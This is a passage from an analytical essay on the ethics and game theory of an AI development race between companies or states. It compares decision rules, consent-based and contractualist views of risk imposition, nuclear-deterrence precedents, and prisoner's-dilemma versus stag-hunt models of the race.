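The worked example valued a safe win by the rival at 0.5. A developer that values that outcome more highly should hold back at a lower risk of catastrophe. If hurried systems carry a risk h and the rival's safe win is worth v, racing beats holding back by (0.5 − 0.4v)(1 − h) − 0.098. In the last column below, only the developer's own risk rises, while the rival's stays at 10%.

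| Value of the rival's safe win | Holding back is better if all hurried systems carry a risk above... | ...or if the developer's own does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 12% |

With a value of 0.9, two developers could both do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite decisions. One that put the risk from hurried systems at 5%, the survey's median, should race, while one that put it at 50%, close to Hinton's higher figure, should hold back.

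These thresholds assume that a careful system carries only a 2% risk. Bensinger and colleagues expect current methods to lead to extinction, and might well say that a slower pace alone would not help. If hurried and careful systems both carry a 95% risk, and the rival's safe win is worth 0.5, racing scores 0.038 and holding back scores 0.028. Even at that level of risk, a single developer has no reason to slow down while its rival carries on. Such a high risk would instead justify stopping all developers, and Bensinger and colleagues accordingly call for government action.

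Many people treat vague probabilities differently from known ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second can explain that. Decision theorists can represent such uncertainty as a range of probabilities. For example, the developer might value the rival's safe win at 0.9 and be able to say only that the risk from hurried systems is between 5% and 50%.

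| Risk from hurried systems | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.868 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.503 | 0.028 |

A developer that acts only when one option is better across the whole range cannot choose, because neither is. The worst-case rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989 compares the lowest expected value of each option and favours holding back, by 0.503 to 0.475. Minimax regret, which minimises the most that could be lost by choosing the worse option, favours racing, because wrongly racing loses at most 0.028 and wrongly holding back could lose 0.035. Racing also has the higher expected value at the midpoint of the range, 27.5%, but by less than 0.004.

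The worst-case rule considers only the highest risk in the range. If the risk turns out to be 5%, the developer has given up 0.035 by not racing. Whoever sets the range also decides the answer, since the same rule would favour racing if the range stopped at 25%.

The rule doesn't always favour caution, because the consequences of losing are vague too. If the rival's safe win might be worth as little as 0.5, racing has the better worst case, at 0.375 compared with 0.323. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who warn that this kind of reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war.

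A developer may do better to learn more about the risk before choosing whether to race. Suppose it still values the rival's safe win at 0.9 and thinks that risks of 5% and 50% are equally likely. If it has to choose without knowing which is the true risk, it gains only 0.0035 on average by racing instead of holding back. If it could find out first, it would race at 5% and hold back at 50%. That would add 0.014 to its average gain, four times what it gains by racing without knowing.

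## May a developer impose such a risk on everyone else?

The calculations so far have used the developer's own values. But a catastrophe would also ruin billions of people who aren't racing, most of whom have little reason to care which company comes first. Even if the developer's calculations are correct, it may have no right to take the risk on their behalf.

### Private and social stakes

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players competing to deploy AGI and compares their choices with those of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best total outcome. Suppose that deploying costs 10, that the system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The table shows the minimum value a safe system would need to have for each party to deploy it.

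| Who decides | Minimum value of a safe system |
|---|---|
| Two competitors | 11 |
| One developer with no rival, counting only its own losses | 122 |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | 233 |

A developer with no rival needs a 90% chance that its system is safe before it will deploy, to cover the cost of 10 and its own expected loss of 100. The planner also counts the other player's expected loss of 100, and so requires a higher chance of safety. A developer would therefore deploy too early even without competition. Competition lowers the chance of safety a developer requires much further, because a competitor compares winning with losing rather than with nobody deploying.

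Tan's planner counts only the two players. If everyone else together would lose 100 times as much as one player, including their losses would raise the minimum to about 11,300. But a planner who counted those losses would also have to count everyone else's gains from a safe system.

The same gap appears in the worked example, where the developer valued a rival's safe win at 0.5 and preferred racing by 0.172. An outsider who doesn't mind which company wins would value the rival's safe win at 1. For her, racing scores 0.900 and holding back scores 0.908, so the developer's decision to race adds 0.8 percentage points of risk and brings her no benefit.

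### Expected value for everyone

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. On the simplest version of their view, a developer may impose the risk if doing so has a higher expected value than any alternative, counting each person equally.

This test is more demanding than it sounds. In the worked example, racing added 64 million expected deaths, so it would have to do enough good to offset them. Faster medical progress could count toward that only if racing brought superintelligence sooner. On Bostrom's figures, getting superintelligence four months sooner could make up for 0.8 percentage points of risk. But if the rival is racing anyway, superintelligence will arrive at about the same time whether or not the developer races, so the developer can't take credit for those four months.

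The test is easier to pass when the rival is an authoritarian state, because outsiders may also care a great deal about who wins. Even then, many people would object that a good total isn't enough to justify imposing the risk on others.

### Consent and unequal shares

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery. But a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds, and nobody has sought consent from most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill.

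Professional risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that this formula leaves out essential facts about whether the people in danger chose the risk and who will get the benefits. Elsewhere, Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic is plausibly such a system, because drivers endanger each other but nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel.

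An AI race looks much less like a fair system. A farmer in Kenya puts no AI developer at comparable risk, has no say in what developers build, and owns no shares in their companies. If AI would bring the farmer better medicine and faster growth, that may be a good reason to build it, but it is hardly a reason for one company to rush to build it before another.

A right against risk also has to allow ordinary activities, since almost anything we do might kill somebody. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with absolute prohibitions can become either absurdly demanding or so easy to escape that they hardly affect decisions. Hansson avoids this problem by letting benefits override the right, but then people can argue about how large the benefits must be and how fairly they must be shared.

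Consent also cannot mean that everyone has to agree. If it did, one objector could stop a developer from racing, and one patient hoping for a cure could stop it from slowing down. Governments can sometimes accept risks for their citizens, which is one reason to prefer laws on AI to company policies. But no government can accept risks for the citizens of other countries, and future people have no government to accept risks for them.

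In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) rejects an argument that may tempt a patriotic racer: if each of us would risk death to defend our country, we should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction to defend it. He replies that someone may be willing to risk her own life only because she expects others to live on if she dies, so her willingness doesn't commit her to risking everyone's life.

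### What each person could reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism offers a way to compare people's objections without requiring everyone's consent. An act is permissible if one can justify it to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists therefore compare individual complaints, and don't let many people's small benefits add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. That makes risk awkward for them, because they have to decide whether a person's complaint depends on her chances beforehand or on what actually happens to her.

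Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges a risky choice by each person's chances beforehand, a view called ex ante contractualism. In one of Frick's cases, a deadly virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand children would die if we chose the second vaccine, but it is arguably the better prospect for every child, so Frick thinks we may choose it.

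This approach gives very different results for a race between companies and a race between states. If one company races another, an outsider can reject the extra 0.8 percentage points of risk, since she gets nothing in return. If the rival is a state that would set up a world dictatorship, racing also cuts the chance that the rival wins safely from 81% to 45%. An outsider should accept the extra risk in that case if life under the dictatorship would be more than about 2% as bad for her as a catastrophe. Someone who supports the rival's government would see no benefit in making its win less likely.

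However, Frick's approach handles extinction poorly. Like the models of Jones and Bostrom, it treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in a hundred, because each living person has the same complaint in both cases and people who would never be born have none.

Rüger argues that contractualists should instead adopt an amended ex post approach, which looks at the harms people actually suffer. On this approach, the strongest complaint in the vaccine case would come from a child who dies, because a paralysed leg is a smaller burden than death. The usual objection is that this would forbid too much, since air travel and building work also eventually kill someone. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

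*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* makes a different distinction, which may matter more for AI. It proposes discounting a complaint by the objective risk rather than the epistemic risk, which is the risk given what we know. A 10% estimate of catastrophe from a finished AI system may mostly reflect epistemic risk, because the system may already have aims that will lead to disaster and the developer can't tell whether it does. If it does, then under this proposal people's complaints against deploying it are close to full strength, even though the developer put the risk at 10%.

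Compensation helps to justify many ordinary risks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises the ex ante view for failing to explain why people harmed by a socially useful practice should be compensated. A developer can promise compensation for smaller accidents, but nobody would be left to pay or receive it after an extinction.

### Aversion to ruin

Some people will refuse a gamble with a positive expected value because they can't bear the possible loss. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that such risk aversion can be rational and should affect the risks we take for others.

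Expected utility can be calculated by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. In Buchak's theory, a person may first adjust that chance with a function r. A cautious person might use r(p) = p^2.5, which turns a 95% chance of avoiding disaster into a weight of about 88%. Buchak illustrates the idea with two climate policies and their effects on future people:

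| | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drastic warming | 5% | 1% |
| Utility if it happens | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Utility if it doesn't | 500 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | **−25** | **−100** |
| **Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p^2.5** | **−764** | **−248** |

Expected utility favours the industrious policy, but the cautious person strongly prefers the other policy. Buchak considers both attitudes reasonable. She then proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have. She tentatively suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The function in the table comes near that limit.

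When the same function, with Buchak's cautious weighting, is applied to the worked example, holding back becomes better once the rival's safe win is worth more than about 0.89, instead of 0.98. A developer that values the rival's safe win at 0.9 would have to hold back when it chooses for other people, even if it would take the gamble for itself. If it puts that value at 0.5, racing is still better, because a cautious person also wants to avoid the rival's victory.

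One objection is that too much caution harms people too. Someone who dies for lack of a cure could complain that we were not bold enough. Buchak answers with the example of a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to take the risk. She admits that she doesn't know why the two complaints differ. The example is also more convincing for a short delay than for one that costs lives.

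A defender of expected utility can also say that we don't need a special rule. Broome (2013) points out in *A small chance of disaster* that an unlikely disaster may be the most important consideration even in an ordinary expected utility calculation. Whether it is depends on how bad the disaster would be, which is a moral judgement.

### A precedent from the nuclear debate

During the Cold War, philosophers argued about a similar choice. A superpower that kept its nuclear weapons accepted some risk of nuclear war. If it disarmed alone, it would reduce that risk but make domination by its rival more likely. In 1980 Gregory Kavka defended deterrence on utilitarian grounds, using what he called the Disaster Avoidance Principle.

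Kavka designed the principle for people who can rank the outcomes by probability and by badness but can't put reliable numbers on either. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?* (Seager 1984) explains that Kavka thought the lack of reliable numbers ruled out a straightforward expected utility calculation. In such cases, according to the passage McMahan quotes, it is rational to "select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". The principle applies even if the disaster one still risks is the worse of the two. Kavka believed nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so he favoured deterrence.

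McMahan found a gap in this argument. Each policy carries some risk of both disasters, so Kavka also needed to assume that war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. Without that assumption, the rankings don't show which policy has the lower total risk of disaster. McMahan also proposed a rival principle, that we should reduce the chance of the much worse disaster even if that makes the lesser one more likely, provided that the increase isn't significantly greater than the reduction and there are no other serious drawbacks.

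The worked example supplies numbers for comparing the two principles, if we count a safe win by an authoritarian rival as the lesser disaster:

| | Only the rival races | Both race | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9.2% | 10% | 2% |
| Rival wins safely | 81% | 45% | 49% |
| **Either disaster** | **90.2%** | **55%** | **51%** |

If the rival is bound to race, Kavka's principle favours racing too. McMahan's doesn't support holding back, because that would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.8 points while making the rival's victory 36 points more likely. But if the rival is just another company, its victory isn't a disaster, and Kavka's principle favours holding back because that carries the lower risk of catastrophe. On either principle, mutual restraint is better than a mutual race.

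Kavka allowed an exception. If nuclear war was likely under deterrence, he wrote, avoiding disaster altogether became "a rather forlorn hope" and avoiding the worse disaster mattered more. He thought the risk of war was low, but a developer that believes its system has a one in three chance of killing everyone can't cite him to justify taking that risk.

Other philosophers rejected Kavka's conclusion. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), Lackey recalls arguing three years earlier that deterrence failed even on utilitarian grounds. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed America. To save lives overall, deterrence would then have to make war at least fifteen times less likely.

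Even people who accepted nuclear deterrence often did so conditionally. The American Catholic bishops accepted it in 1983 only as a step towards disarmament. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, credits Joseph Nye with making conditional acceptance more workable by listing ten practical criteria for avoiding nuclear war. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, still held that some risk was unavoidable and that the moral task was to find the best way to reduce it.

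### Necessity and the duty to search

The necessity condition is the moral rule that a person may impose a harm or risk only if no less harmful way of reaching the same end is available. For example, if a man is breaking into your house to kill you, you may not shoot him if locking a steel door would stop him just as well.

In real choices, the less harmful option may also be less reliable. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Seth Lazar argues that, roughly, a defender may choose the more harmful option only if a reasonable person, judging on the available evidence, would think the extra protection justifies the extra risk of harm. Harm to innocent people weighs more heavily than harm to an attacker. Nearly everyone an AI race endangers is innocent, so a developer needs a better justification than the householder does.

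The condition matters even to people who think that a large enough danger can override ordinary moral rules. Kavka (1987) notes in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that philosophers such as Robert Nozick and Michael Walzer describe some acts as absolutely forbidden but may allow exceptions when those acts are *necessary* to prevent catastrophe. An AI developer that appeals to such an exception is claiming that no less dangerous option would prevent the catastrophe.

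A developer can't know that imposing the risk is necessary unless it has looked for alternatives. If it has never asked its rivals whether they would slow down, it has little evidence about one of the most important ones. A sincere belief that they would refuse isn't enough, because that standard would let people justify any harm as necessary by taking care not to find out about other options. The developer's claim should therefore be judged on the evidence a reasonable person would have looked for and found, as well as the evidence it already has.

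How hard one has to look depends on the time available and on what is at stake. In Hansson's example, a man who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is unloaded, and still object if somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. An AI laboratory has to look much harder than a householder with an intruder at the door, because it has months or years to think rather than seconds, and it is putting everyone at risk.

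The potential benefit of looking for a deal is also large compared with the effort it takes. In the worked example, an agreement by both sides to hold back would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, preventing 640 million expected deaths. A search with only a one in a hundred chance of producing that agreement would save 6.4 million lives in expectation. The developer could keep racing while it searched, so fear of falling behind is a poor excuse for not starting. The search may have other drawbacks, such as revealing secrets or making the developer appear weak, but they would have to be very large to outweigh that benefit.

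A developer must look for less dangerous ways of competing as well as agreements with rivals. Kavka defended a small nuclear arsenal that could deter an attack, and thought it far better than the policies the superpowers followed. McMahan compared existing deterrence only with complete disarmament, and conceded that his argument was "of limited significance" because he hadn't considered options in between. A developer has less excuse for the same omission if it compares racing at full speed only with giving up.

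If an honest search for a deal fails, the developer could say that it has no less dangerous way to win, at least until circumstances change. It would still have to show that winning is worth the risk. Shooting a thief isn't permissible merely because it's the only way to stop him from taking your bicycle.

### "Someone worse would do it anyway"

A common defence is that someone worse would build it anyway. Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of a similar argument in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more zeal. A consequentialist would probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions.

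Even if we consider only the consequences, having a more dangerous rival doesn't justify a developer's risk unless its work replaces the rival's instead of adding to it. Suppose the developer's system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 10%. If the developer wins and keeps the rival's system from ever being used, it halves the risk. If both systems are used and their risks are independent, the total risk is 14.5%, which is higher than if the developer had stayed out. The developer also makes things worse if its progress causes the rival to hurry.

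When these conditions hold, the plea can be a good one. In the worked example, where the rival will race regardless and only the winner's system matters, racing lowers the total risk as long as the developer's hurried system carries a risk below 8.4%. The developer has to be safer than its rival, though not by much, and people tend to overestimate how safe they are.

A developer that believes its system is safer than a rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If the loss is 1,000 and the difference is five percentage points, the premium is 50. Deploying costs only 10 in the earlier illustration, so the developer would want to deploy first even if its system were otherwise worthless. The premium is larger for developers that fear catastrophe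 more.

Tan finds versions of this reasoning in the public positions of Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest. Suppose two developers each believe their own hurried system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the other's carries 10%, when both really carry 10%. Each calculates that racing will reduce the total risk from 9.2% to 7.5%. Both therefore race, and the total risk is 10%, when it would have been 2% if both had held back.

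Kavka describes a nation in which every citizen secretly opposes nuclear retaliation but wrongly believes that all the others support it. After an attack, enough of them would still do their part, some because they were sure someone else would press the button if they didn't. They might even be right, and the nation would retaliate although nobody wanted it to. A developer that defends itself by saying "someone worse would do it" may be in a similar position, and it could find out by telling its rivals that it would stop if they did.

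## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

If a developer offers to stop on the condition that its rivals do too, their response depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believed the offer would be tempted to exploit it by racing, so an agreement would need penalties or something else that changed the payoffs. In a stag hunt, the rival would want to accept, and the two sides would mainly need to convince each other that they meant it.

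The worked example can show which game a given set of numbers produces. The only missing payoff is the one for a developer that races alone. That developer wins safely 81% of the time, which contributes 0.81. The rival's careful system wins safely 9.8% of the time, and the developer values that outcome half as much as its own win, so it adds 0.049, for a total of 0.859. The example assumes that the rival has the same preferences, valuing its own win twice as much as the developer's.

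| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0.735, 0.735 | 0.503, 0.859 |
| **Developer races** | 0.859, 0.503 | 0.675, 0.675 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives the developer 0.124 more than holding back if the rival holds back, and 0.172 more if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.675 each, although they would get 0.735 each if both held back.

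### Changing the risk and the rival

The result depends on the 10% risk of catastrophe from a hurried system. A higher risk would make racing worse but would not change the value of mutual restraint.

| Risk from a hurried system | Both hold back | Developer races alone | Both race | Developer holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.735 | 0.859 | 0.675 | 0.503 | Prisoner's dilemma |
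| 30% | 0.735 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.413 | Stag hunt |
| 70% | 0.735 | 0.319 | 0.225 | 0.233 | Holding back is dominant |

The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe rises above about 24%. Above that level, a developer whose rival holds back would rather hold back too, because it prefers an even contest between two careful systems to a near-certain win with a dangerous one. Above about 67%, it should hold back even if the rival races.

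When the risk is just above 24%, though, mutual restraint is hardly easier to achieve in the stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 25%, the developer should hold back only if it is at least 92% sure that the rival will too. The confidence it needs falls to 67% at a risk of 30% and to 18% at a risk of 50%.

How much each side values a safe win by its rival matters as much as the risk of catastrophe. The next table assumes that both sides place the same value on a safe win by the other.

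| Value of the rival's safe win | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 46% | 46% to 80% | above 80% |
| 0.5 | below 24% | 24% to 67% | above 67% |
| 0.8 | below 11% | 11% to 46% | above 46% |
| 0.9 | below 6% | 6% to 30% | above 30% |
| 0.95 | below 4% | 4% to 18% | above 18% |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the rivals value each other's safe wins at less than about 0.82, and a stag hunt if they value them more. Two American laboratories could therefore be in a different game from the United States and China, even with the same technology.

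These ranges also assume that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If each system can cause one independently, and the rival's safe win is worth 0.5, the prisoner's dilemma still ends at about 23%, but holding back becomes dominant at about 28% instead of 67%.

### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reduce the race to four quantities. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If they go at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both pay a cost c, which represents the danger of AGI built in a hurry. One country's expected payoffs are:

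| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country races** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival holds back, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by racing, which is the bottom left payoff minus the top left. The first term is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. If this term exceeds c, the country should race, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the country should hold back as long as its rival does. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and its payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

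If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.1, racing alone is worth 0.4 × 80, or 32, before subtracting the cost c, so the game changes when c exceeds 32.

| | c = 10 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Country races alone | 82 | 42 |
| Both race | 50 | 10 |
| Country holds back alone | 18 | −22 |
| **Game** | **Prisoner's dilemma** | **Stag hunt** |

The developer in the first section put the same values on winning and losing safely. Its 10% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of about 100, which is well within the range where the race is a stag hunt.

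If the rival races, the country gains 32 by racing too, however large c is, because one racer is enough to cause the whole loss. The country loses c even if it holds back and still comes first. The model therefore has no level of danger at which a country should hold back alone, unlike the worked example. If a second racer added a further loss, d, racing would be the best reply to a racing rival only if d was below 32. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if the danger grew with the number of racers.

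The model also assumes that speed helps a country win and that winning is better than losing. But an accident during a hurried project might cause a public backlash that slowed it down, and a country that came second might profit from copying the first. Either would reduce the temptation to race. Both countries in the model have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the danger, which is a strong assumption to make about the United States and China.

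### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons for both sides to stop. They grant their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

They then describe three dangers a state would have to survive to win. The first is war. A system that could defeat a nuclear power would threaten that power's existence, so the nuclear power might attack the data centres before the system was finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard with something so large. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected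 to win themselves, but that would require a race so close that the state had no lead to use for safety work.

The second danger is loss of control. For one state to pull decisively ahead, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. The third is that the few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as its enemies, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

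Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude, each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their argument only if the second player's payoff is read first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. So they expect that verification could work even if it were "far from perfect".

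In another of their examples, however, the United States is about to build superintelligence, and building is safer than refraining. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it refrains, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would rather that nobody built, but escaping it takes a great deal of trust.

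The one in nine and the 90% differ because the two examples are based on very different dangers from winning. In the first, a state that wins alone gets 2 instead of 10, losing most of what it would have had under mutual restraint, while in the second it loses only a tenth. If the combined chance of war, loss of control or tyranny at home were 50%, a state in the second example would need to be at least 50% sure of its rival's restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely loss of control is, so it makes a better case for the label than for the claim that imperfect verification would be enough.

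The label depends on the assumption that states mainly want to survive. Such a state wants to win only to keep anyone else from winning, so it has no reason to build superintelligence if its rival won't. A government that wanted to dominate others, or expected enormous benefits from superintelligence, might keep racing even if its rival stopped.

Mutual restraint here means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the worked example, by contrast, two sides that hold back still compete, but more slowly, and the rival still wins half the time. If the rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe, the example remains a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 46%. States that fear each other's victory may therefore find an agreement to stop more attractive than an agreement to slow down, though stopping also means giving up more.

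Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, revise them after each part of their argument, and end with the payoffs of a stag hunt.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings severe risks | 3 | 4 | **1** | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | **3** | 1 | 0 |
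| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | **5** | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They chose the numbers to illustrate an ordering and warn readers not to give them much weight otherwise. But the ordering depends on which payoffs they apply each argument to. They apply the severe risks only to the payoff when both countries race, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races alone also builds its system in a hurry, so most of those risks should lower its payoff too. In the worked example, lowering the payoff for racing alone is what ends the prisoner's dilemma, so their argument about risk may be stronger than they make it look.

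The last revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, is less well supported. After the third stage, racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the other side races, so the game becomes a stag hunt only with this increase. The reason given for it is that countries that aren't racing could work together on safety and would be less likely to fight. This is plausible, but those benefits come from successful cooperation, so someone who doubts that the two countries could cooperate will also doubt the 5.

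### Would the winner dominate?

Much of the temptation to race comes from the belief that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. One reason is that AI may improve gradually, so that being one step ahead isn't enough to dominate a rival. If AI had 30 levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Another is that military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and better software can't quickly produce the factories needed to build them.

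A large lead may also be hard to keep. Catching up can cost less than advancing the frontier, partly because a laggard can train its model on the leader's outputs. It can also try to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at about level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a major state. A country that expected to lose could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

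An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might still turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that no country would have the advantage if control were lost.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the leader would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, so even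 a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

The rival could make the task harder by adding decoys or choosing its movements at random. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities. Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what nuclear weapons can do for a weak country. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the Americans can't safely invade it. On this view, an AI boom could make a country far richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed neighbour.

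Fearon concedes that better targeting might help a country seize disputed territory, for example in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also says his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful. He deals mainly with invasion and coercion, so a country that feared economic dependence or foreign propaganda could accept everything he says about submarines and still badly want to win the race.

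If he is right, A and B are closer together than supporters of racing believe. Halving the gap in the RAND example from 80 to 40 would halve the cost at which the game becomes a stag hunt, from 32 to 16. But his argument also weakens part of *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence can't overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent it, so one of the three dangers of racing is smaller. The danger that AI escapes human control remains, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that.

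In the same volume, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. A government might race or attack because it feared a first strike that its rival could not have carried out.

### The case that rivals will compete anyway

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about the United States and China. In his simplest game, which they play once, their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. He then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each addition makes the competition worse.

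Root's simplest game assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so it shows what follows from that assumption but doesn't test it. Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage is a realistic option. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by another RAND researcher, argues that threats to cripple a rival's AI projects aren't credible. Root's last version of the game includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, which he finds could create conditions for cooperation. Like Abraham and colleagues, he concludes that enough shared danger can change the game.

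Others think the gains from winning the race outweigh the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could mean never catching up. In a close race, either side could break a treaty and reach superintelligence before the other caught up.

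The same post quotes a 2026 argument by Hunter Ash that deterrence can't work for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but people who fear AI think building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If one country secretly succeeds in building one, its rival can't retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

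In the post's calculation, winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and the winner's AI causes doom with probability p. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. If this is above 0, a side gains by building even when its rival has stopped, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both sides prefer stopping together to racing each other. It becomes a stag hunt when p is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

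The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because it concerns what to do when the other side has stopped, and a side can lose only if the other builds. Ash's fear of losing is therefore no reason to call the race a prisoner's dilemma, though it does make the stag hunt harder to escape.

The developer in the first section expects 0 if neither side builds, −10 if it builds alone, −46 if both build and −82 if only the rival builds. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, and the developer should hold back if it is more than 78% sure that the rival will too. If losing safely were worth −100 instead of 20, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the developer would need to be 90% sure. So Ash's worry about a secret project is a good reason to demand strong verification.

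The post's weak point is its assumption about how bad doom is compared with how good victory is. One commenter suggests that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously. If W were as large as D, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma up to a 50% risk of doom.

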